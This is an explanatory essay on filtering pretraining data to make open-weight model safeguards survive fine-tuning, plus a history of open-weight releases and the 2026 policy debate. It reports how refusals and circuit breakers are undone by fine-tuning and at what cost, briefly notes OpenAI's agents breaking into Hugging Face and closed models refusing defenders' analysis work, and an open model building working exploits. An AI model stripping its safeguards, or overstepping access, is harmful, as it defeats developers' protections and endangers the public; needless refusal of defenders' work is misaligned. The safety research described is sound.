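Nous says guardrails belong in the software around a model, while EleutherAI has looked for a safeguard that stays in the weights after someone downloads them. Developers usually teach a model to refuse after pretraining, when it already has the knowledge it is meant to withhold. This changes how the model responds but leaves most of the knowledge in place, so anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues wrote in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that people could consistently undo existing safeguards of this type in several hundred training steps or fewer.

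Deep Ignorance, a paper by researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested removing text on a dangerous subject before pretraining so that the model never learns it. A fair test needs at least two models pretrained from scratch on data that differs only in the removed text, so a researcher who can only download finished models can't run one.

### How the filter worked

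The researchers chose knowledge that might help someone make a biological weapon. They worked with a harmless stand-in, a public test called WMDP-Bio. It has about 1,200 multiple-choice questions on background facts that such a person would need, and comes with 24,453 scientific papers on the same subjects. The filter had three steps:

1. A language model, Meta's Llama 3.3, read the papers and listed about 6,000 terms typical of them.
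2. A simple program searched more than 400 million documents for those terms. About nine in ten contained fewer than two and went straight into the training data.
3. A small classifier scored the remaining documents. It had learned from about 198,000 examples to tell risky papers from ordinary biology and other text. Documents with high scores were left out.

Filtering took a day and a half on 80 processors and added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

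The team then pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, using the same architecture as the Pythia model of that size. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of higher-quality and more specialised text. One model trained on the unfiltered data. For the "strong filter" model, the researchers removed every document that the keyword search had flagged, about 8% of the web text and 9% of the later text. For the "weak filter" model, they filtered the web text the same way but kept flagged documents in the later text if the classifier rated them harmless, so they removed only 5% of that text. The keyword list therefore accounted for most of the filtering, and the classifier had a smaller role than the three steps suggest.

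### What the filtered models knew

WMDP-Bio is easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder format that scores each answer separately by its likelihood, and the filtered models did no better than chance in that format.

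The researchers reported no loss of unrelated abilities. This is most accurate for the weak filter, because EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account of the study, mentions slightly lower scores on a general knowledge test with the strong filter.

For comparison, the team protected an unfiltered model with circuit breaking, one of the best earlier methods. Circuit breaking adds a small set of weights, trained after pretraining, that scramble the model's internal activity whenever a dangerous subject comes up.

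| Test | Filtering | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with the options shown | Less knowledge than the unprotected model | Less still |
| Answers scored separately | Close to chance | Slightly worse than filtering |
| After fine-tuning on Wikipedia text | Still works | Fails |
| After fine-tuning on the biology papers | Still partly works | Fails early |
| With the answer supplied in the prompt | Fails | Works |
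| With fine-tuning and the answer supplied | Fails | Fails |

For the study's main result, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the WMDP biology papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models learned some of the missing biology but still knew less than the unfiltered model at the end. Circuit breaking failed after a small fraction of that training, which is the basis for the claim that filtering is more than ten times as resistant. The Wikipedia result means that a business could accidentally destroy a circuit breaker while adapting a model to its own documents.

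### How much protection this gives

Three hundred million tokens is about 1/1,800 of the models' pretraining text. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this isn't much, since anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can run a few thousand more at little extra cost. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) put the cost of reversing the safeguard at under $100 for someone who already has suitable data.

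The data may be the larger obstacle. WMDP's makers spent over $200,000 on their datasets and tests, and O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. They also say nobody knows how good the data would have to be. In their experiment, the attacker had ideal data because the exam questions came from the same kind of papers as that data.

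A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered at close to chance without the abstracts, but did almost as well as the unfiltered model with the right abstract in the prompt. The researchers reasoned that such a model adds little, because a person who can find the document can also read it. That argument is reasonable for a single exam question but much less convincing for an agent that searches the web, combines dozens of papers and plans the next step. Programs such as Hermes Agent now let people use open models in this way.

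The team also tried to strengthen the filter by adding false biology to the training data. This failed and often raised the models' scores, perhaps because they learned enough vocabulary even from false text to guess better.

Filtering also doesn't seem to work on bad behaviour in general. *Safety Pretraining*, by Maini, Goyal and colleagues, describes a 1.7-billion-parameter model built with safety measures in its pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues tested filtered versions of this model and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which appear in only a few documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or eagerness to comply, which a model can pick up from almost any text.

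### Larger models and stronger attacks

Studies from 2026 suggest that filtering has a bigger effect on bigger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. When they removed whole documents from the training data, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. When they removed individual tokens instead, the figure was 1/7,000.

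Removing tokens works better than removing whole documents because useful information also appears in unrelated documents. GPT-2, for example, learned some basic French from stray phrases in English web pages. Rathi and Radford also answered a common objection to filtering, that a model must understand a danger to refuse to help with it. Their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did.

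Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, studied models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Developers usually publish the weights of such models. The team removed all viral proteins from the training data and trained models of up to 3 billion parameters. As model size increased, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses, but just as much for other proteins. Because the filtered models still improved with size, a large one may predict the effects of viral mutations better than a small unfiltered one.

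The researchers could also restore the lost abilities by fine-tuning on the removed proteins. This cost more for larger models, but only about $80 in computing even for the largest.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make that kind of recovery harder. After every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining, they took one step that adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had filtered out. They counted how many tokens of medical papers each model had to train on before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives the results in millions of tokens. RMU is a method for making a model forget a subject after pretraining, and the researchers applied it to a filtered model.

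| Parameters | Documents removed | Tokens removed | Documents removed, then RMU | Documents removed, with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

For the largest model, suppression increased the training needed about 20-fold. General ability barely declined, though the model did somewhat worse on biology, which overlaps with medicine.

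Document filtering looks very weak here, since 100,000 tokens is about the length of a novel, whereas the models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted training on 300 million. However, the two studies measured different things. A model can probably get better at predicting medical papers quite quickly by picking up their style, but it needs the facts to pass an exam. A claim about resistance therefore means little without a description of the test used.

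Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, tested the *Deep Ignorance* models and dispute that the missing information explains the models' resistance to tampering. O'Brien and colleagues had already warned that a better attack than the ones they tried might succeed. The 10,000-step result therefore shows how well the models resisted particular attacks and doesn't guarantee that they would resist others.

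The models in these experiments are far smaller than the strongest open models, some of which have trillions of parameters. A bigger model trained on more text has more chances to learn from whatever the filter misses, and may be better at working out a missing fact from related ones. The trend up to 3 billion parameters is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether filtering will work in models a thousand times larger.

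### Hacking and ordinary programming

Filtering is probably harder for hacking than for biology. The facts in WMDP-Bio come from a fairly small body of specialist papers, but hacking relies mostly on general programming skill. Programmers do much the same work to find a flaw whether they want to repair it or exploit it. Anthropic, which is developing an alternative to filtering called GRAM, concedes that some skills with harmful uses may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

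The Chinese company Moonshot has tried this approach on a large model. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in October 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model succeeded 81.0% of the time, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the restrictions. Nobody outside the company has verified these figures. If they are right, the restricted model fails twice as often but still succeeds about four times out of five. It is also better at hacking than the model it replaces.

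This was only a partial trial of EleutherAI's approach. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed hacking material from a later training stage and from the exercises it used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The model may well have learned about hacking earlier, in its main pretraining. A stricter filter might work better, but it might also make the model worse at programming, which few developers would accept in a product they sell for coding.

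Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Like the rule Leahy once described for EleutherAI, this limit rises as other developers' models improve. A modest filter could do harm if it leads a company to believe a model is safe enough to publish when it would otherwise have kept the weights private.

### Use by other developers

OpenAI was already filtering training data when *Deep Ignorance* appeared. According to documentation quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), the company removed harmful material, especially on biological hazards, from the pretraining data for its open-weight model. O'Brien and colleagues had found several developers that mentioned such filtering, but none that explained exactly what they removed or how well it worked. EleutherAI therefore gave outsiders the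 first detailed public evidence on filtering at this scale, though it didn't originate the idea or use it first in a major product.

Anthropic published a similar experiment in the same month. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's pretraining data. The filter cut the model's advantage over random guessing by a third on a test of harmful knowledge and left its useful abilities intact.

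Other researchers try to confine dangerous knowledge to one part of a model, so the developer can remove that part before release. Maiwald and colleagues point out that this produces two models from one training run, which lets the developer reserve the full version for trusted users. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) studies this kind of control as a way to offer capable models widely with less misuse. The approach suits a company that sells access to its models better than a group that publishes everything.

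Filtering could also be misused. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that the same methods can remove historical events or political views from a model's knowledge, and that anyone who manipulates a public dataset can influence other developers' models unnoticed. EleutherAI's open data and code make such changes easier to detect, but a government that wants a censored model can also use the published filter.

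### What the earlier releases contributed

The project drew on people, software and donors that EleutherAI had gathered over the previous five years. Biderman had the original idea. She and two teammates, O'Brien and Quentin Anthony, had worked on Pythia. The team reused Pythia's architecture, ran the general tests with the Evaluation Harness, and cited the GPT-NeoX library in its paper. CoreWeave, which had supplied the processors for GPT-NeoX-20B, donated more for developing the filter.

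The study was possible mainly because of the experience the group had gained by building models for release. The weights of the earlier models contributed almost nothing, because the team trained the new ones from scratch. The team didn't need the Pile either, since the web text came from DCLM, a newer public collection by other researchers.

Safeguards for open models are now a main part of EleutherAI's safety programme. EleutherAI says it is developing safeguards that survive fine-tuning and studying deception, flattery and whether models can tell when someone is testing them. With FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, it runs the Open-Weight Pretraining Safety Accelerator. The name suggests support for more work like *Deep Ignorance*, but EleutherAI gives no details in its description of its programmes.

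O'Brien has since been building Geodesic Research, a new lab for compute-intensive safety research. In one of its projects, he and his colleagues removed nearly all discussion of AI from the pretraining data of a 7-billion-parameter model, to test whether it would behave better without training on text about misbehaving AI. O'Brien reports a modest improvement in a simple test. Adding synthetic text about well-behaved AI helped far more.

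### Could another institute have done it?

Anthropic's experiment shows that a large company could work on safeguards built during training, and Biderman told Fortune that such companies "could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it." EleutherAI says companies keep quiet about pretraining because they fear competitors and copyright lawsuits, while universities and non-profits have mostly found pretraining too expensive.

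Cost was less of a barrier for smaller models. Maini's team, largely at Carnegie Mellon University, built its 1.7-billion-parameter model at about the same time. Glarou and Jaggi, at the Swiss university EPFL, trained their largest model on five processors. The UK AI Security Institute could also have looked for another partner to train a 6.9-billion-parameter model. O'Brien recommends model reports from Ai2, Stanford's Marin project and Nvidia alongside EleutherAI's, so EleutherAI was not the only group that trained models and published its methods.

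Without EleutherAI, Anthropic would therefore have published the basic finding at almost the same time. A public set of filtered and unfiltered models this large might have appeared months or a year later. Rosati and colleagues needed those models to challenge the study's explanation. EleutherAI had invited outsiders to try to break the models and withheld only the text that the filter had removed.

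## Whether open models would have come anyway

Anthropic could have produced part of what EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* contributed, and other developers could have built substitutes for EleutherAI's language models. How much credit and blame EleutherAI deserves for those models therefore depends on how long people would have waited for a substitute.

### The period without a substitute

The table shows when the main open-weight models became available and whether EleutherAI then had the strongest open English model of this type.

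| Weights available | Model | Developer | Largest size (parameters) | Was EleutherAI ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI | 1.5 billion | – |
| March 2021 | GPT-Neo | EleutherAI | 2.7 billion | **Yes, narrowly** |
| June 2021 | GPT-J | EleutherAI | 6 billion | **Yes, clearly** |
| December 2021 | FairSeq | Meta | 13 billion | No |
| February 2022 | GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | 20 billion | **Yes, narrowly** |
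| May 2022 | OPT | Meta | 175 billion | No |
| July 2022 | BLOOM | BigScience | 176 billion | No |
| February 2023 | LLaMA | Meta | 65 billion | No |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 2.8 trillion | No |
| Mid-2026 | Qwen 3.8-Max | Alibaba | 2.4 trillion | No |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 2.8 trillion | No |

Very large recent models usually use only some of their weights on each token, so their sizes aren't strictly comparable with the older ones.

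EleutherAI was ahead for about twelve months, nine in 2021 and three in 2022. Its lead was large only from June to December 2021, when the alternatives to GPT-J were the weaker GPT-Neo and GPT-2. Google had published T5, with up to 11 billion parameters, in 2019, but had designed it to turn one text into another, so it was a poor replacement for a model that continues a text.

OPT ended EleutherAI's lead for good. Anyone could download the versions with up to 30 billion parameters, and researchers could apply for the full-size model. BigScience, an international project coordinated by Hugging Face, trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer and let anyone download the full model. Meta gave LLaMA only to approved researchers, but copies were circulating online within about a week. Meta reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat the full GPT-3 on most tests, so few people who only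 wanted a capable model still had a reason, other than the licence, to choose one from EleutherAI.

These dates limit both the credit and the blame that EleutherAI deserves. NovelAI's customers got GPT-J in 2021, when no other open model came close, so EleutherAI can take credit for several months of that service. Yannic Kilcher published GPT-4chan in June 2022, when he could have used a Meta model of about the same size instead of GPT-J, so EleutherAI bears little of the blame for what his bots wrote. Some effects last after comparable models appear, because a study from 2021 can lead to others and a start-up can keep its early customers, but this is equally true of good and bad uses.

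The gap lasted longer for researchers who needed the training data, such as Carlini and colleagues, because Meta did not publish the data for FairSeq or OPT. BLOOM came with well-documented data in July 2022. Pythia had no close substitute until early 2024, when the research institute Ai2 released OLMo with its data and checkpoints, and even OLMo lacked Pythia's eight sizes trained on the same text in the same order. From mid-2022 onwards, researchers who wanted to trace a model's behaviour to its training data would have struggled without EleutherAI's models, but abusers and most companies could easily have done without them because they don't need training data, checkpoints or matched model sizes.

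### How researchers use company models

Companies' releases have since supported much research, including most of the 258 papers that Miller and colleagues found to need a model's weights. Companies made seven of the eight model families in that study, and a government-backed institute made the other, Falcon. The study is therefore evidence that open weights in general are useful for research, but it provides no direct evidence about volunteer groups.

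The sample used by Miller and colleagues may also leave out the volunteer groups' most useful models. They chose families that people downloaded often and that appeared repeatedly on Hugging Face's leaderboard. They acknowledge that this excludes weaker models that researchers value for their training data or checkpoints, a description that fits Pythia. None of the eight families they chose came with its pretraining data.

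In the study, 49 of the 100 most cited papers that mentioned GPT-2 in the title or abstract needed its weights, about the same as the 50 for Llama 3, which Meta released five years later. A small, old model is enough for many experiments, so GPT-J added less to research than its lead in test scores suggests.

Researchers can sometimes use an API instead of weights. In one safety study, a team weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it through OpenAI's API on a handful of harmful examples. But the company decides what the API allows. While Miller and colleagues were working on their study, OpenAI halved the amount of data a researcher could upload for fine-tuning.

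University researchers contributed to 87% of the papers that needed weights, and company researchers contributed to half. Many papers had authors from both. Universities benefit from open weights, as EleutherAI expected, and so do companies.

### Did EleutherAI start a race?

To blame volunteers for a race among open models, critics need evidence, beyond the order of release dates, that EleutherAI's releases led another developer to publish earlier or to publish more.

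In its papers on OPT and LLaMA, Meta mentioned EleutherAI only as one of the few developers that had already published large models. It added in the LLaMA paper that none of those open models could compete with the best closed ones. Meta did not give EleutherAI as its reason for publishing.

GPT-NeoX-20B can't have prompted Meta to build OPT, its copy of GPT-3, because Meta had finished training the largest OPT model by January 2022, a month before EleutherAI announced GPT-NeoX-20B. GPT-J is a more plausible influence, as it had been public for about four months when that training began. Meta also had its own reason to copy GPT-3, since it objected that outsiders could not study such models, and it had the money and engineers to build one.

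BigScience began in spring 2021, only weeks after GPT-Neo came out, so that one small model probably didn't inspire an international project with its own supercomputer time. EleutherAI members later worked on BigScience, so the group had some influence on it, mainly by sharing its experience.

Sam Altman wrote in a 2022 email that he wanted OpenAI to publish a model before a competitor did. This is the best evidence that open releases put pressure on a leading company, but OpenAI didn't publish the weights of another large language model until gpt-oss in 2025. Any pressure it felt from open releases in 2022 was too weak to make it publish a model of its own.

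If EleutherAI did lead to OPT or LLaMA, it is partly responsible for the benefits of those models as well as the harms. Without EleutherAI, people who wanted to misuse a strong open model would have had to wait longer for one, and so would the safety researchers who used Meta's. Greater influence would make EleutherAI responsible for more of both, but wouldn't by itself show whether the benefits outweighed the harms.

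Today's main publishers of open models have commercial and political reasons to release them that would exist without volunteers. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* notes that Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models, and that Alibaba can use its models to attract customers to its cloud service. China also supports its AI companies through an $8 billion national fund. Moonshot had a practical reason to publish Kimi K3. Krywko's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026) reports that the company stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling the model because it had run out of computing capacity. Publishing the weights let other companies run K3 on their own machines.

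Developers without such a side benefit have much less reason to publish. Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, said of an expensive model, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." RedMonk dates the real race between open and closed models to December 2024, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published an impressive model. About a month later, Nvidia's market value briefly fell by more than half a trillion dollars as investors reacted, an effect on a scale that no volunteer release matched.

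Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, reversed the race argument. He argued that if only a few companies have full access to very powerful models, everyone who wants money or power will compete for it. He predicted that some will steal the weights, while others will spend about $100 million to train their own model or take jobs at the companies and agencies that control access. He thought it safer to let many people use such models and help defend against their misuse.

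Howard is right that secrecy gives people a reason to steal or copy a model. But publishing one model doesn't end the competition to build a better one, and companies have kept racing since strong open models became available. His argument also barely applies to EleutherAI's early releases, which were too weak for anyone who wanted the most powerful technology.

### Do public weights advance the state of the art?

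People on AI safety forums have argued about the related question of whether outsiders use open weights to improve the best models or mainly to study safety. Those who worry that outsiders will improve the best models cite Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. It was never the best of its kind, but its users found ways to merge models, keep a character looking the same across pictures, and control an image's composition. People with this worry expect similar advances with open language models and see early signs in model merging and new agent designs.

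Their opponents accept that this happens but think it matters little. They doubt that merging has improved the best language models much, and they say people would have invented the useful agent designs with closed models anyway. They also argue that open weights suit safety research better than capabilities research, because a release provides a finished model. Safety researchers often want to check the properties of such a model, while capabilities researchers want to know how to train a better one.

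The papers that Miller and colleagues reviewed don't support such a neat division. Most of the researchers fine-tuned a finished model, usually on new data, and many of the projects aimed to make a model better at subjects such as mathematics, chemistry or medicine. Others made models cheaper to run. Nvidia researchers, for instance, compressed a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model to 8 billion and reported that the smaller model beat every other model of similar size.

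Most of this work helped small models catch up. One team merged a general model with a biology model and, after some fine-tuning, got results comparable to GPT-3.5 Turbo's on medical tests. That was useful to people who couldn't send medical data to OpenAI, but it did not advance the frontier.

A 2022 method from university researchers helped leading developers by greatly reducing the memory and computing that attention needs for long texts, and at least seven other papers in the sample used it. The researchers tested it on GPT-2, but it only speeds up the calculation and doesn't depend on what the weights have learned, so they needed a public design more than a trained model. YaRN, which Nous Research and others developed using LLaMA, is better evidence that outsiders can use released weights to find something new. The optimists are therefore probably right that open weights have advanced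 the frontier only slightly, but wrong to suggest that researchers use them mainly for safety.

### Who leads in late 2026, and by how much

Chinese companies made nearly all of the strongest open-weight models of 2026. RedMonk names Nvidia's Nemotron and Thinking Machines' Inkling as rare exceptions. It also cites a report that the Chinese share of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in mid-2026. Meta, once the main Western publisher of open-weight models, kept the weights of its newer Muse Spark model private. The French company Mistral published Large 4 in November, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

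Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, as it had promised. CafeF's *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?*, a Vietnamese report on that month's Chinese releases, puts the download at about 1.56 terabytes and says that running the model takes a server with around eight of Nvidia's professional processors. Few volunteers own such a server, so smaller open models are a better guide to what people with a single graphics card can use. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on one card match the frontier's performance within a year.

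Estimates of how far the best open models trail the best closed ones vary with the test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures only hacking, while Epoch AI uses a general index.

| Test | Date of estimate | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | October 2025 | 3 months (about 7 points) |
| Epoch AI, general index | May 2026 | 4 months (8 points) |
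| AISI, separate hacking tasks | July 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated attacks on networks | July 2026 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking index | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

Epoch AI compares a gap of 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Public tests may overstate how capable open models are, though. One forum analysis found that the lag was almost twice as long on tests whose questions developers could not see.

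AISI tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 70 hacking tasks and on simulated company networks. One simulated attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, at roughly half the cost. Open models had somewhat narrowed the lag behind closed models, which AISI had measured at 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. But AISI warned that open models might not match the large jumps that two closed models had made in April 2026.

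Later tests suggest that Chinese models still trailed the leading American ones. The Decoder reports that the UK institute and its American counterpart found Kimi K3 better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading American models. By late November, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's general index, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites an estimate that the lag could grow to nine months, because Chinese companies have lost access to some rented chips and American companies have made it harder to train on their models' answers.

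A model that is six months behind can still do damage. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The lag helps defenders only if they can fix flaws and get the fixes to users before open models can exploit them.

### The letter for open weights

In July 2026, less than a week after Kimi K3 appeared, senior US officials suggested banning American companies from using Chinese models. Technology companies responded on 24 July with an open letter, which Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories argued that open weights make AI cheaper, increase competition and give customers control over the technology they use. They accepted that nobody can recall published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace, but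 thought defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. More than 270 organisations, including EleutherAI and Nous Research, had signed by 3 August.

A recent incident supported the signatories' argument about defence. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that month, closed commercial models refused to help analyse the attack, so Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. This shows that defenders can benefit from open weights, but not that they benefit more than attackers. Closed developers could also solve part of the problem by giving trusted defenders a less restricted version of their models.

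Google and OpenAI signed within days, but Anthropic did not. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) wrote that his company had never asked for a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He disagreed that broad access necessarily favours defenders. For example, he feared that a capable model could help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while a defence would take years. The Indian Express reported in *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* that he wanted safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and controls on chips and on the large-scale copying of closed models' answers.

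A testing requirement could still keep many open models off the market. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* notes that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and that Amodei's statement doesn't spell out what should happen then.

Money partly explains the two camps. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that chip makers gain from every additional model, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models nobody else has. But OpenAI signed despite this commercial reason not to.

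AI safety groups mostly stayed out of the argument, even though many of them worry that nobody can keep an open model safe. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author shares that worry, was also neutral. He reasoned that closed models, being about six months ahead, would give some warning of an AI takeover, and that criminals would cause smaller disasters first, prompting governments to act. He admitted that bioterrorism might not follow that pattern, because attacks are so rare that AI could become very dangerous before anyone tried one.

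Four days after the letter for open weights, employees of the leading AI companies published another letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reports that 1,324 of them asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. They were worried about competition among their companies, and volunteers have almost no part in that competition.

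Volunteers also play only a small part in the dispute over open weights. EleutherAI and Nous are two names in a list of more than 270, and the officials who suggested a ban were thinking of large Chinese companies. Nous mostly fine-tunes models that such companies have published. If both groups stopped releasing models, people could still download strong open models from Moonshot or Z.ai.

EleutherAI may have more influence on how those companies prepare their models. According to CafeF, Tencent said it had removed instructions for cyberattacks from the training data for Hy4, a 770-billion-parameter model whose weights it promised to publish later. There is no evidence that Tencent got the idea from EleutherAI, and OpenAI and Anthropic had also filtered training data. But any company that wants to do the same can start from the filter, models and test results that EleutherAI and its partners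 published with *Deep Ignorance*.
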